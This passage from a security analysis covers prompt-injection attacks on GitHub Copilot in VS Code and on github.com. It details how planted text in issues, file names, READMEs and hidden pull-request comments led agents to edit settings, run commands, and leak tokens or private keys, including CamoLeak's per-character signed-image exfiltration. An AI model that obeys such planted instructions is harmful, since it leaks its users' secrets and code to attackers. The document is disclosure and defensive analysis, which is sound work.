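The confirmation prompt made the leak harder to hide but did not prevent it. The security company Tenable, which contacted GitHub in July 2025 about instructions hidden in file names, tried to send data out through the Simple Browser, the page-fetching tool and the `curl` command. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a trade-off between the number of files an attacker had to add to a project and the number of actions the victim had to approve by mistake. GitHub planned no fix because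 it said Workspace Trust should prevent the attack. Workspace Trust would not have helped in Stepankin's case, where the text came from an issue that a developer could read while working in a trusted project.

More extensive browser tools for agents became generally available in VS Code in July 2026. According to GitHub (2026), approval prompts still apply, and administrators can turn the tools off or limit the sites that agents and the built-in browser can reach.

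### A changed command for starting an MCP server

Like Rehberger's attack on the auto-approve setting, the remaining exploit ran code by editing a settings file, but it did not use the terminal tool. VS Code can connect to an MCP server at a web address or start one on the developer's computer by running a command stored in a configuration file. Anyone who can change that file can choose what VS Code runs.

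Stepankin's planted text made the agent edit his personal VS Code settings. The agent changed the entry for GitHub's MCP server from a remote service to a local program, whose start command opened the macOS calculator. The text's next instruction was to get information about a second issue, which gave the agent a reason to use the GitHub server again. VS Code reloaded the configuration as soon as the edit was complete, and the calculator opened before Stepankin could review the change.

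As in Rehberger's attack, the developer could see the edit but could not undo it in time to stop the command. Personal settings apply to every project, so the altered setting could have remained a threat after the developer closed the project where they had read the issue.

The ban on edits outside the workspace, in place by the time of GitHub's post, was enough to block this demonstration because the personal settings file was outside the project. In July, Microsoft had also moved MCP configurations from the main settings file to a separate `mcp.json` file, to keep settings organised, according to the release notes. This offered little protection by itself, because VS Code automatically moved any server added to the old file into the new one.

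The prompt to trust a server after its configuration changes is a more direct defence. According to VS Code's current documentation, it can still apply to servers configured outside the project, as this one was.

### What the model tests showed

Stepankin could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant of the three, once he had adjusted the planted text. Adding a condition that was already true, such as the current date, seemed to make the models focus more on the text. Referring to other parts of the conversation also helped. For example, Copilot added a standard sentence after tool results, and Stepankin used it as a cue for the model's next action. GitHub has since changed the wording, but an attacker could look for another phrase to use, since VS Code users can inspect the requests that their own editor sends.

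VS Code set the model's temperature to 0, which made a successful attack easier to repeat because a model at that setting consistently favours the most likely next word. An attacker could therefore refine the planted text in their own copy of Copilot and expect similar results from the same prompt later.

A victim's prompt would differ, however, because it would include material from their own project, which can change the model's response. Stepankin's observation therefore applies most clearly to repeated tests on one set-up. He does not give the number of attempts or a success rate for any model.

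These results are for models available in mid-2025 and do not show how newer ones would respond. A more resistant model would have made the exploits less likely to work, but the flaws were in VS Code, which would still have sent the token without asking the user whenever a model made the wrong tool call.

### The controls GitHub announced

GitHub listed six changes to VS Code, some of which had already reached users:

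- a list of all the tools available to the model, including those from extensions and MCP servers
- a way for users to choose which of those tools the model can call
- tool sets, which let users prepare different groups of tools for different tasks
- confirmation before the agent reads or writes files outside the workspace or the set of open files
- a dialog in which the user must trust an MCP server before it starts
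- policies that let organisations disable agent mode, MCP servers or tools from extensions

The confirmation for files outside the workspace would have been the most useful against the token leaks. The token was in a file in the home directory, so a developer who refused the request to read it would have kept the token out of the conversation. The attack would have failed whichever tool the model tried to use to send data out.

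Developers could also have stopped each exploit by choosing in advance which tools agent mode could use, an option Microsoft had extended to all built-in tools in June. But they would have had to anticipate which tools an attacker might misuse. A developer loses little by turning off the page-fetching tool in a project that needs no online documentation, but turning off the edit tool removes one of the main reasons to use agent mode.

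GitHub was also experimenting with controls that do not depend on the model recognising an attack. One is the dual-model design, which typically keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from powerful tools. Another is information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Such a rule could have blocked any message containing the token from reaching an outside site, even if the model had followed the planted instructions. GitHub gave no release date for either control.

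### Whether confirmations and containers can carry the defence

In the meantime, GitHub relied on user confirmations and recommended Docker containers or Codespaces as further protection. It suggested that better models might eventually need fewer confirmations, but wrote that "for now, we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model".

Planted text cannot persuade the editor to skip a mandatory confirmation dialog. Stepankin succeeded because the dialogs were missing or came too late, and adding them interrupted the attacks whatever model the developer used. But this approach requires VS Code's developers to identify every tool call that could do harm, including those made possible by new features, and the later `file://` flaw shows how easily they can miss one.

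The dialog must also show the user what they are approving. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes CVE-2026-41613, a flaw in the window that VS Code displayed before installing an MCP server from a link. The window left out part of the configuration that VS Code would save, so even a careful user could approve a server without seeing all of it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw. Even with a complete dialog, a developer who has approved many harmless requests may not notice a token in a long address.

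A container would have confined the command in Stepankin's MCP exploit, and it could have protected the token if the developer had kept the token file outside the container. But the agent needs access to the project's source code, and many projects also need credentials. If the container has unrestricted internet access, an attacker can still try to send out whatever is inside. According to VS Code's documentation, a container's access to the host computer and the network depends on its configuration.

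Codespaces have the same limitation, and the later RoguePilot attack leaked a GITHUB_TOKEN from inside one.

VS Code now offers a sandbox for agent commands, but it would have helped with only some of these exploits. Users can configure it to cover MCP servers that VS Code starts for a session, in which case it could have restricted the command in Stepankin's MCP exploit. It does not cover built-in tools, so it would not have stopped the agent from reading the token file and sending the token through the page-fetching tool.

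A list of permitted sites is a better defense against the token leaks. VS Code's network filter lets an administrator specify which domains agents can contact, and a list without Stepankin's site would have blocked both leaks even if the developer had approved the request. The list has to be short to be effective, and someone has to turn the filter on.

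## Other editor features that led to code execution or data leaks

Stepankin looked for harmful uses of the tools that VS Code offers to the model. Ari Marzouk, the third researcher Microsoft credited for CVE-2025-53773, studied how the rest of the editor responds after the model uses one of those tools. Code editors have long started programs and downloaded files in response to the contents of a project folder. Marzouk found that an agent could trigger these features with ordinary file edits that needed no approval. He disclosed the work in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster, a play on IDE (integrated development environment).

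### What IDEsaster covered

According to The Hacker News, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws over six months, 24 of which have CVE numbers. The flaws affected Copilot and rivals such as Cursor, Windsurf, Roo Code and Zed. Marzouk said several of his attacks worked against every AI code editor he had tested.

Copilot seems to account for a small share of the 24 CVEs. The Hacker News names ten of them, and two of those are in Copilot (CVE-2025-53773 and CVE-2025-64660). Copilot was also open to a data leak that has no CVE number. When Microsoft published the two CVEs, it knew of no attacks on real victims that used either one.

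In all the attacks, the model follows planted text and makes a tool call that runs without a confirmation prompt, usually to edit a file in the workspace. An ordinary editor feature then reacts to the edited file by running a program or contacting a website.

In Rehberger's attack, the edit gave the agent more freedom, and the agent then ran the attacker's command with its terminal tool. In Marzouk's attacks, the editor itself performs the harmful action, so the agent doesn't need the terminal tool and no confirmation prompt for terminal commands appears.

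Marzouk blames this on companies treating an editor's older features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years" when they assess the risks of adding an agent. That assumption was fair while the developer made all the edits in a trusted project, but an agent can make edits there at a stranger's request.

### A JSON file that sends data out

JSON is a text format that many programs use for settings and other structured data. A JSON file can include the address of a schema, a document that defines which fields the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema to point out mistakes and suggest field names.

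In Marzouk's attack, the planted text leads the model to read a sensitive file and then write a JSON file in the workspace. The JSON file includes a schema address on the attacker's site that contains the stolen data. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

Stepankin's two token leaks also hid the data in a web address, but they used the page-fetching tool and the Simple Browser. Approval prompts for those tools would not stop the schema leak, because the request comes from the editor's JSON support. The confirmation for sensitive files would not normally stop it either, because the default list does not include JSON files with ordinary names.

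Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie have CVE numbers for their versions of this leak, but Copilot and Amazon's Kiro do not. Anthropic responded to the leak in Claude Code with a security warning. The Hacker News does not mention a fix for Copilot. The method can be useful to an attacker even without a CVE number, as the later RoguePilot attack used it to extract a token from a Codespace.

### A setting that names a program

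VS Code can check PHP code for errors by running the PHP program on the developer's computer. The setting `php.validate.executablePath` specifies where that program is. Marzouk's planted text made the agent change this setting in `.vscode/settings.json` so that it pointed to an executable file containing malicious code. The editor would then run the attacker's file instead of PHP.

A developer who never writes PHP may still be at risk, because an agent that can create files can create a PHP file for the editor to check. A similar attack uses `.idea/workspace.xml`, a JetBrains editor settings file that can hold the path to the Git program.

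Microsoft filed Marzouk's PHP attack under CVE-2025-53773, the number it also used for the auto-approve attack published on Embrace The Red. Both attacks edit the same file, but Marzouk's changes which program the editor starts and leaves confirmation prompts on.

Since version 1.104, VS Code has required approval for edits to `.vscode/settings.json`, which interrupts both attacks. But knowing that CVE-2025-53773 is fixed isn't enough to tell whether Microsoft closed both routes.

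### Workspace files for several folders (CVE-2025-64660)

A developer can open several project folders in one VS Code window as a multi-root workspace. VS Code stores the list of folders in a `.code-workspace` file, which can also contain settings. Marzouk showed that an agent could edit this file to override the workspace's settings and run code.

The default list of sensitive files in version 1.104 included dotfiles, such as those in the `.vscode` folder. A workspace file usually has a name like `project.code-workspace`, which doesn't start with a full stop, so it could hold dangerous settings without matching the dotfile rule. Marzouk probably used this gap.

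Roo Code, another AI extension for VS Code, had the same weakness. *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (mrubens, 2025) explains that the extension did not protect workspace files in the same way as the `.vscode` folder. Roo Code's developers published this on 4 September and fixed the weakness in version 3.26.0, eleven weeks before Microsoft announced its own fix.

The Roo Code attack worked only if the user had turned on automatic approval for file writes, and the planted tasks ran when the user reopened the workspace. The Hacker News describes an attack that required no user action, not even reopening the workspace, because the products approved edits inside the workspace by default.

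Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 20 November 2025, credits Marzouk, Tarek Nakkouch and AmeenBasha M K and lists VS Code 1.106.2 as the fixed version. In its scenario, an attacker with access to the repository adds a malicious file, and the user trusts the file and asks Copilot for help. Microsoft does not mention workspace files, so the link between the vulnerability number and this mechanism comes from The Hacker News.

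Microsoft also revised its severity rating. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) records the original score of 5.7, for a flaw that let an attacker bypass a security feature and change data. Five days after publication, Microsoft relabelled the flaw as remote code execution and raised the score to 8.0. The estimated difficulty of the attack stayed the same, but Microsoft now also counted the loss of confidentiality and availability, which raised the impact part of the formula from 3.6 to about 5.9. A company that prioritized updates by the first score would have treated this one as a medium risk.

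### A patch tool that checked the wrong path

On 13 May 2026, *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026) described a way to bypass the confirmation for sensitive files. VS Code's list of protected files included the targets, but VS Code checked the wrong files against it.

The attack starts with a GitHub issue. When a maintainer clicks "Code with agent mode" on the issue, a new Codespace opens and Copilot automatically takes the issue's description as its task. The researcher, ahacker1, had already found one attack through this button, probably CVE-2025-62222, the flaw in which VS Code failed to protect new files. Microsoft credits an anonymous finder for that CVE, but its *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a crafted issue and a user who turns on "a particular mode" for it. After VS Code's developers fixed the earlier flaw, ahacker1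 asked Hacktron, an AI bug-hunting tool, to find a bypass, and it did.

Some models edit code with a patch tool that can change several files at once. A patch can add a file, update one, or update one and move it. Before applying a patch, VS Code checked the names of the files the patch would add or update against the sensitive-file rules, but it did not check the destinations of moved files. When it applied the patch, it wrote each moved file to its destination and overwrote any file already there.

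In the demonstration, Copilot creates two harmless files. Another patch moves one over `.git/config`, which holds the project's Git settings, and the other over `.vscode/settings.json`. The new Git configuration names a program for Git to run when it connects to a server. The new editor setting makes VS Code fetch changes from that server automatically. At the next fetch, Git runs the attacker's command, which sends the Codespace's GITHUB_TOKEN to the attacker's site.

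ahacker1 says the attack can succeed without any action after the click. But the same post says "the user is likely to approve" the change to the editor setting, which suggests that a dialog may still appear. Without that setting, the command could still run the next time the developer fetched changes manually. The flaw also let the tool write outside the workspace, where an attacker could alter the files a command shell runs when it starts.

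The exploit worked with GPT-4.1 and, more slowly, with GPT-5 mini and Raptor mini. It could not work with Claude models, even if they followed the planted text, because they did not have the patch tool. "Code with agent mode" chooses the model automatically. Users without a Copilot subscription had only GPT models by default, which made them easier targets than paying customers, who might get Claude.

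The post gives no CVE number, fixed version or vendor response. The best match is CVE-2026-41109, published the day before. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes planted instructions that get past "path validation safeguards" and change protected files without the user's consent. Microsoft scored it 8.8, fixed it in VS Code 1.119.1 and credited Alexander Tan. The match is uncertain because Microsoft doesn't name Hacktron or the patch tool. Microsoft also describes the victim as opening a malicious package file in Visual Studio, although it lists only VS Code as affected.

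### Instructions in a file name

Tenable reported that when a developer sent a message in agent mode, VS Code included a list of the project's files and folders. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a file name, and the model would receive them even if the developer never opened or mentioned the file.

Tenable put an instruction in a file name for an AI assistant to read the file and follow its contents. The file contained an instruction to run a setup script before doing anything else. The script sent a harmless file from the computer, one that records the macOS version, to an outside website. The developer could set off the attack by typing "hello".

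Tenable tested the attack with Copilot Chat 0.28.0, VS Code 1.101.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The attack did not succeed every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Tenable argued that people in agent mode may approve actions quickly, and that running a setup script is plausible in many projects. It rated the flaw as medium severity, which seems right because the attack needs both a strangely named file and a user who approves an action carelessly.

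Tenable had difficulty reporting the flaw. GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, a bug-reporting service that Tenable said it was unable to use. In August 2025, after GitHub had made Copilot Chat's code public, Tenable found instructions there to contact Microsoft instead. Microsoft asked for a video, but Tenable noticed the request only in September. On 3 October, Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability because it fitted the intended design of Workspace Trust. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October, and two days later Microsoft said it was passing the information to its engineers.

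Few maintainers are likely to accept a contribution with a whole sentence as a file name, so the attack mostly threatens people who download a stranger's project, which is the case Workspace Trust is meant for.

### One approval for a whole session

In a December 2025 demonstration, veganmosfet asked Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in VS Code, to clone a project and summarise it. Cloning required a terminal command, so VS Code showed a confirmation prompt. The user in the demonstration, tired of such prompts, chose to allow all commands for the session. The demonstration did not need a flaw in the protection for settings files.

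From then on, the agent could run commands without asking. A hidden comment in the project's README contained an instruction to fetch a fuller description from a website. That page contained a riddle with a 30-second time limit, and solving it required downloading and running a Python script. Copilot called the page a puzzle and followed the instructions, and the script opened the calculator.

Copilot saved the script directly to disk, so its contents never became part of the conversation. Even a model that could recognise malicious code could not have checked the script without first reading the file.

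The option the user clicked had much the same effect as the auto-approve setting in Rehberger's attack, except that the user granted the permission. Microsoft would therefore probably not call this a vulnerability, and veganmosfet reports no CVE or vendor response. The example is still realistic, because people often use agents to clone a project and see what it does.

### Copilot CVEs from November 2025 to September 2026

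Microsoft has continued to publish CVEs for Copilot in its editors, but it sometimes reuses titles, so a title alone may not identify a flaw. It gave CVE-2025-64660 and a different flaw in February 2026 the same title, and it called at least three 2026 flaws "GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability". The table lists the CVEs that public evidence links to prompt injection.

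| CVE | Published | Effect | Evidence of prompt injection | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62222 | 11 Nov 2025 | Code execution from an issue | Stated by GitHub | 8.8 | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2025-62449 | 11 Nov 2025 | Edits to sensitive files | Stated by GitHub | 6.8 | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2025-62453 | 11 Nov 2025 | Bypass of sensitive-file protection | Planted file that Copilot reviews | 5.0 | VS Code 1.105.0 |
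| CVE-2025-64660 | 20 Nov 2025 | Code execution through a workspace file | Reported by The Hacker News | 8.0 | VS Code 1.106.2 |
| CVE-2026-21256 | 10 Feb 2026 | Code execution in Visual Studio | Stated by Microsoft | 8.8 | Visual Studio 17.14.26 and 18.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-21523 | 10 Feb 2026 | Code execution in VS Code | Stated by Microsoft | 8.0 | VS Code 1.109.2 |
| CVE-2026-41109 | 12 May 2026 | Changes to protected files | Stated by Microsoft | 8.8 | VS Code 1.119.1 |
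| CVE-2026-70335 | 11 Aug 2026 | Commands without confirmation | Stated by Microsoft | 7.8 | VS Code 1.132.1 |
| CVE-2026-81380 | 8 Sept 2026 | Leak of development data | Implied by the described effect | 5.3 | VS Code 1.136.2 |

Lam Jun Rong of the Singapore student group NUS Greyhats found CVE-2025-62453, another way to bypass the confirmation for sensitive files. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attacker with access to a repository who plants a file and waits for the user to ask Copilot to review it. Microsoft classified the cause as a failure to validate the output of generative AI.

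Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-21523 to prompt injection and a gap between checking something and using it. That description would also fit Hacktron's finding, but Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026) links the CVE to a different feature, which types a preset reply when a program in the terminal prints certain text. According to meganrogge's *Terminal auto replies restriction* (2026), this feature could repeatedly run commands in folders the user had trusted earlier, and it stayed active in other folders until the user opened a new window. VS Code's developers responded by making it a restricted setting. They list 1.109.1 as the fixed version, but Microsoft lists 1.109.2 for the CVE, so the link between the CVE and this feature is also uncertain.

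The August 2026 entry is the closest to the original case. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* describes instructions in a web page, repository file or tool response that make the agent run commands without a confirmation prompt. Rehberger's attack had the same result a year earlier, and the two flaws have the same score. Microsoft does not explain how the instructions bypass the prompt, but it rated exploitation "more likely", compared with "less likely" for the 2025 flaw.

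Action1's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability* reports that an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-81380 to make agent mode send private data, including environment variables, to an outside service. Environment variables often hold credentials. Lutra Security's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the fixed version and the severity score, which is fairly low because the attack is complex and exposes data without changing it.

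CVE-2026-65675, which Microsoft calls *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, probably also belongs in this group. It let an attacker change files the user had not meant the agent to touch, but only if automatic approval for edits was on.

Two other entries from Microsoft share the title *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. One (2026) concerns exposed MCP contents, and the other, from July, concerns a sign-in token that could leak when a user opened a malicious file. Either could involve planted instructions, but Microsoft describes none, and the flaws may not involve the model at all.

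### Whether a list of protected files can keep up

Several of these flaws let the agent reach a file that VS Code was already supposed to protect. The check first missed new files, then specially written paths, and then the destination of a move. A more lasting fix is to check the final path at the moment of writing, whichever tool made the request. The flaw Hacktron found arose because one part of the program read the patch for the check and another part read it again to apply the changes.

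A complete list of files to protect is much harder to achieve, because the developers would have to know about every file that can make the editor, an extension or an outside program such as Git do something dangerous. Extensions add their own settings, and many extensions come from outside Microsoft. Copilot still didn't protect workspace files, which are part of VS Code itself, when Roo Code already did.

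The list is still useful. One rule for `.vscode/settings.json` interrupts both the auto-approve attack and the PHP attack, and it would also catch similar misuse of settings that nobody has thought of yet. The rule rarely inconveniences the user, because an agent seldom needs to edit that file.

The same approach cannot work for the schema leak, because any JSON file will do. Developers edit JSON files constantly and would soon accept the prompts without reading them. It would make more sense for VS Code to ask for approval before it downloads a schema from an unfamiliar site, and before it first runs a program named in a project's settings, however the name got there. These checks apply to the dangerous action itself, so they would work even if VS Code's developers had overlooked a file.

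Marzouk recommends that developers of coding agents give the model's tools as little access as possible and run commands in a sandbox. A sandbox could have limited what veganmosfet's script could do, since the agent started it with a terminal command. It might not have contained the fake PHP checker, which the editor itself would have started.

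## CamoLeak and private code leaked through Copilot Chat images

Images in a chat window can leak data in much the same way as the schema address in a JSON file. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can include an image by its web address. The chat window requests the image to display it, and the request includes any private data that the model has put in the address.

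Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in VS Code in 2024, more than a year before his attack on the settings file. In 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security got past much stronger protection to do it on github.com, in an attack he called CamoLeak.

### The 2024 leak in VS Code

In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Rehberger describes planting instructions in a source code file and then asking Copilot about the code. The model followed the instructions and began its answer with an image from Rehberger's site, with names and codes from earlier in the conversation added to the end of the image's address. When VS Code requested the image, it sent those names and codes to Rehberger's server. The attack needed no tool calls, but it could only leak what was already in the chat.

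Rehberger reported the flaw to GitHub on 25 February 2024. GitHub confirmed it on 6 March, saying it was already tracking the problem internally. Rehberger asked about a fix on 1 June, and GitHub confirmed one on 12 June.

Accounts of that fix differ. It seemed to Rehberger that Copilot Chat no longer displayed Markdown images at all. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, wrote that GitHub had blocked only images from untrusted domains. Vulners' *Source Code and data exfiltration via Github Copilot* summarizes what may be a parallel report of the same flaw, and also describes a list of trusted domains and a warning before the user follows a link. Willison's version is more likely, because VS Code's developers removed remote images from Chat in May 2025, after the trusted-domain flaw in the page-fetching tool. They would have had nothing to remove if the 2024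 fix had already blocked every image.

Willison had seen the same leak in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products. By his account, any chat interface has this vulnerability if it handles both private and untrusted data and supports Markdown images. Copilot Chat on github.com met these conditions in June 2025.

### A hidden comment in a pull request

Mayraz first put a harmless instruction to Copilot in the description of a pull request. Copilot followed it, but anyone who opened the page could read it. He then hid the instruction in an HTML comment, and Copilot still followed it. The repository's owner got the usual notification about the pull request, without the hidden text. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* recommends HTML comments for hiding text, and projects often use them in templates to remind contributors what to include.

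He then opened the same pull request as a different user, and the instruction affected that user's Copilot too. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* says the planted text can affect anyone who visits the page. In the company's example, though, the second user asked Chat to explain the pull request, an ordinary thing to ask about a stranger's code, so opening the page alone was probably not enough.

With longer instructions, Mayraz could control much of what Copilot wrote. In one test, Copilot recommended a malicious package, which he had named Copilotevil, to the user who had asked for the explanation. A developer who trusted the answer might install such a package, so the attacker would not need to leak any data.

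Chat has the same access as the person using it, so a pull request in a public project could expose data from a private repository belonging to the victim's employer. Mayraz had Copilot read a private repository in one of Legit Security's private organisations, convert the contents to base16 (which writes each byte as two characters) and add the result to a link that would send him the data if the user clicked it.

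An attacker could therefore choose a target who helps maintain a public project and open a pull request there with a free account. But the method so far depended on the target clicking a link ending in a long string of characters.

### The content security policy and the Camo proxy

An image would have removed the need for a click, but GitHub's content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from Mayraz's server, even if Copilot included them in its output. A website sends this policy to the browser to list the places from which its pages may load scripts, images and other content.

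GitHub had worked on this rule for years. Its earlier policy (GitHub, 2016) allowed images from GitHub's own domains and a few others, including Google Analytics and Gravatar, a service for profile pictures. The next year, GitHub (2017) explained why even that policy allowed too much. An attacker who could insert a little HTML into a page, but could not run a script, could add an image whose address had no closing quotation mark. The browser would then treat the text that followed, up to the next quotation mark, as part of the address and send it with the request.

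GitHub hired the security company Cure53 to look for ways around the policy, and it found two trusted sites that could be used to send stolen text to an attacker. An attacker could log the text as an event in their own Google Analytics account. Gravatar accepted the address of a substitute picture for users who had none, so a request to Gravatar could end up at the attacker's site. GitHub removed both sites from the list and began loading Gravatar pictures through its own image proxy, Camo.

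GitHub introduced Camo in 2010 to avoid browser security warnings about images. People could put images from other sites in comments and READMEs, and browsers displayed warnings when those images came over an unencrypted connection. GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3* (2010) describes the fix, which was to rewrite the image addresses. The reader's browser requests the image from Camo, which fetches it from the original site. This also hides the reader's browser details from that site, according to GitHub's *About anonymized image URLs*.

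Camo does not fetch just any address. In the format GitHub described in 2017, a Camo address has two parts after the domain name:

`camo.githubusercontent.com / HMAC(K, u) / hex(u)`

Here *u* is the image's original address, which the second part contains in hexadecimal. The first part is a signature, a short code calculated from *u* and a secret key *K* that only GitHub holds. When a request arrives, Camo checks the signature against the address and fetches the image only if they match. The README of GitHub's *camo* lists clearing caches, banning addresses and limiting traffic as the original reasons for signing.

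By 2017 GitHub was also relying on the signature to prevent leaks. It reasoned that an attacker could not insert a valid Camo address "unless you know the entire URL before it was injected". In the attack with the missing quotation mark, the secret becomes part of the address, so an attacker who doesn't know the secret cannot get the finished address signed.

### One signed address per character

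Mayraz found a way to keep the secret out of the addresses. GitHub signs almost any image address for anyone so that READMEs can show outside images. It has an API that accepts Markdown and returns it with every outside image address converted to a signed Camo address.

Mayraz made an image address on his own server for each letter and symbol that might appear in the stolen text. He had GitHub sign the addresses and listed the signed versions in the hidden comment. The planted text framed the leak as a small game in which Copilot had to draw the private text using one image per character.

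Copilot wrote only addresses that GitHub had already signed. The model's choice and ordering of those addresses encoded the secret, and the signature does not cover either. It proves that GitHub processed an address at some point, but does not limit who uses the address afterwards or how often.

The attack spells out the text one character at a time because this requires far fewer signed addresses. Suppose the secret is a 20-character key made of capital letters and digits, which gives 36 possibilities per character. To fit the whole key in one address, the attacker would need to sign an address for every possible key in advance, or 36²⁰ addresses, about 1.3 × 10³¹. With one address per possible character, they need 36. Each request then reveals log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, and 20 requests reveal the key.

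GitHub's reasoning in 2017 was sound for the attacks it considered. Inserted HTML can capture the text next to it, but looking up each character of a secret in a table and choosing the matching image takes a program, and the content security policy was there to stop an attacker from running one in the page. Copilot could do this because it follows written instructions, and it could find the secret anywhere the user had access.

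### A worked example with a dummy key

Suppose a private repository contains the dummy key `TESTKEY0000EXAMPLE42`. A maintainer who can read that repository asks Chat to explain a pull request that contains a hidden comment like the one Mayraz wrote. Copilot searches for the key and writes one image for each of its 20 characters, in order, starting with the addresses for T, E and S. The maintainer's browser allows the images because they come from a GitHub domain, and sends a request for each one to Camo. Camo finds that the signatures are valid and requests the images from the attacker's server. The attacker reads the key from the server's log.

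Caching could hide repeated characters from the server. A browser usually keeps an image it has just loaded and reuses it when the same address appears again, and Camo keeps copies of images too. The dummy key has only 13 different characters, so the server might receive only 13 requests. To prevent this, Mayraz had Copilot add a new random number to the end of each Camo address. The signature covers only the original image address, so the addition presumably left it valid, while the browser and the cache treated each address as new.

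The order of the image requests also matters. In a Hacker News discussion that greyadept started in October 2025, one commenter suggested that the attack depended on chat models producing text bit by bit. The browser requests each image as it appears in the reply, so the requests tend to leave in the right order. If the whole reply appeared at once, the browser would send many requests together and some might overtake others. A second commenter proposed using a separate address for each character in each position, so that an attacker could sort the requests afterwards.

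| Variant | Signed addresses needed | Requests that arrive | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number added, requests in order | 36 | 20 | `TESTKEY0000EXAMPLE42` |
| No random number, repeats come from the cache | 36 | 13 | `TESKY0XAMPL42` |
| Random number added, third and fourth requests swapped | 36 | 20 | `TETSKEY0000EXAMPLE42` |
| One address per character and position | 720 | 20 | `TESTKEY0000EXAMPLE42`, after sorting |

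The last variant makes the planted text much longer. In the 2017 format, a signed address for a 30-character original is about 140 characters long, so a list of 36 takes up about 5,000 characters and a list of 720 about 100,000.

The maintainer would not notice the images, because Mayraz's server answered every request with a single transparent pixel, making the row of 20 look like blank space. The reply might take longer than its visible length suggests, since Copilot also has to write about 2,800 characters of image addresses. A company monitoring its network would see requests from a browser to GitHub, which are normal for developers.

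The attack can also go wrong for the attacker. Copilot has to copy each long signature exactly, and a single wrong character would make Camo refuse the request, leaving a gap in the key. The attacker's server receives requests from Camo rather than from victims' browsers, so if two people asked about the pull request at the same time, their keys might arrive mixed together.

### What Mayraz extracted

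For his main demonstration, Mayraz chose a private project's issue describing a zero-day vulnerability, a security flaw with no fix yet. Copilot read the description and leaked it through the images. He also had Copilot search all the code the victim could access for "AWS_KEY" and send out the result. Keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can give their holder control of a company's servers and data.

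Both were well-chosen targets, because a short text can do great harm. The method is much less suited to copying a whole codebase. A source file of 10,000 characters would need 10,000 images and about 1.4 million characters of addresses, far more than a chat model normally writes in one reply. Legit Security's headline refers to private source code, and the attack could certainly leak pieces of it, but an attacker would do better to look for passwords and keys. Mayraz does not report how often the attack worked or how many characters Copilot got wrong.

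The victims in the demonstrations were Mayraz's test accounts. Some later pages give a different impression. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* refers to real attackers in its title, but it identifies no victim and traces the attack to Mayraz's report. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, classifies the case as an incident whose harm was "realized or imminent". An AI system wrote that text, and the only data theft it mentions is from proof-of-concept attacks.

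### The score of 9.6 and the wrong CVE number

Legit Security reports a CVSS score of 9.6 for CamoLeak but does not say who assigned it or publish the individual ratings behind it. The score could come from Mayraz, GitHub or the handling of his report on HackerOne.

CamoLeak's CVSS score of 9.6 is possible, if a little high. CVSS has a second formula for flaws whose effects go beyond the vulnerable component, as they arguably did here, since text in one project exposed data in another. That formula gives 9.6 for an easy network attack that requires user action but no privileges and causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CamoLeak didn't take anything offline, and with no loss of availability the score is 9.3, which is still Critical.

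Several of the editor flaws in the previous sections have CVE numbers, but Legit Security mentions none for CamoLeak. VPNCentral wrongly gives the number as CVE-2025-59145. The official record, MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), assigns that number to an unrelated case with a score of 8.8. On 8 September 2025 an attacker used phishing to take over the account that published color-name, a small JavaScript package, and released a version that tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. NVD's *CVE-2025-59145 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, has the same description.

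The dates also rule out a connection between CVE-2025-59145 and CamoLeak, because GitHub reserved the number on 9 September, almost four weeks after it had fixed the flaw. A security team that looked up the CVE to check whether it was safe from CamoLeak would inspect its JavaScript packages instead. CamoLeak required no software update from users, because GitHub fixed Chat on its own servers.

### What the fix removed

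GitHub told Mayraz that it had fixed the vulnerability as of 14 August 2025, about two months after he found it. Mayraz (2025) published his account on 8 October.

According to Legit Security, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix more narrowly, as a ban on using Camo to leak sensitive user information. Both can be true, because SecurityWeek follows the wording of GitHub's message to Mayraz and gives the purpose of the change, while Legit Security describes how GitHub achieved it.

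A narrower fix than removing all images would have been hard to design. Rejecting unsigned addresses would not have stopped the attack, because Mayraz's were all signed. Displaying only images whose addresses already appeared in the pull request would also have failed, because he had put the whole list there himself. A limit on the number of images would still have let a little information through with each reply. Developers lost little from the removal, because an explanation of code rarely needs a picture from another website.

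### What it left in place

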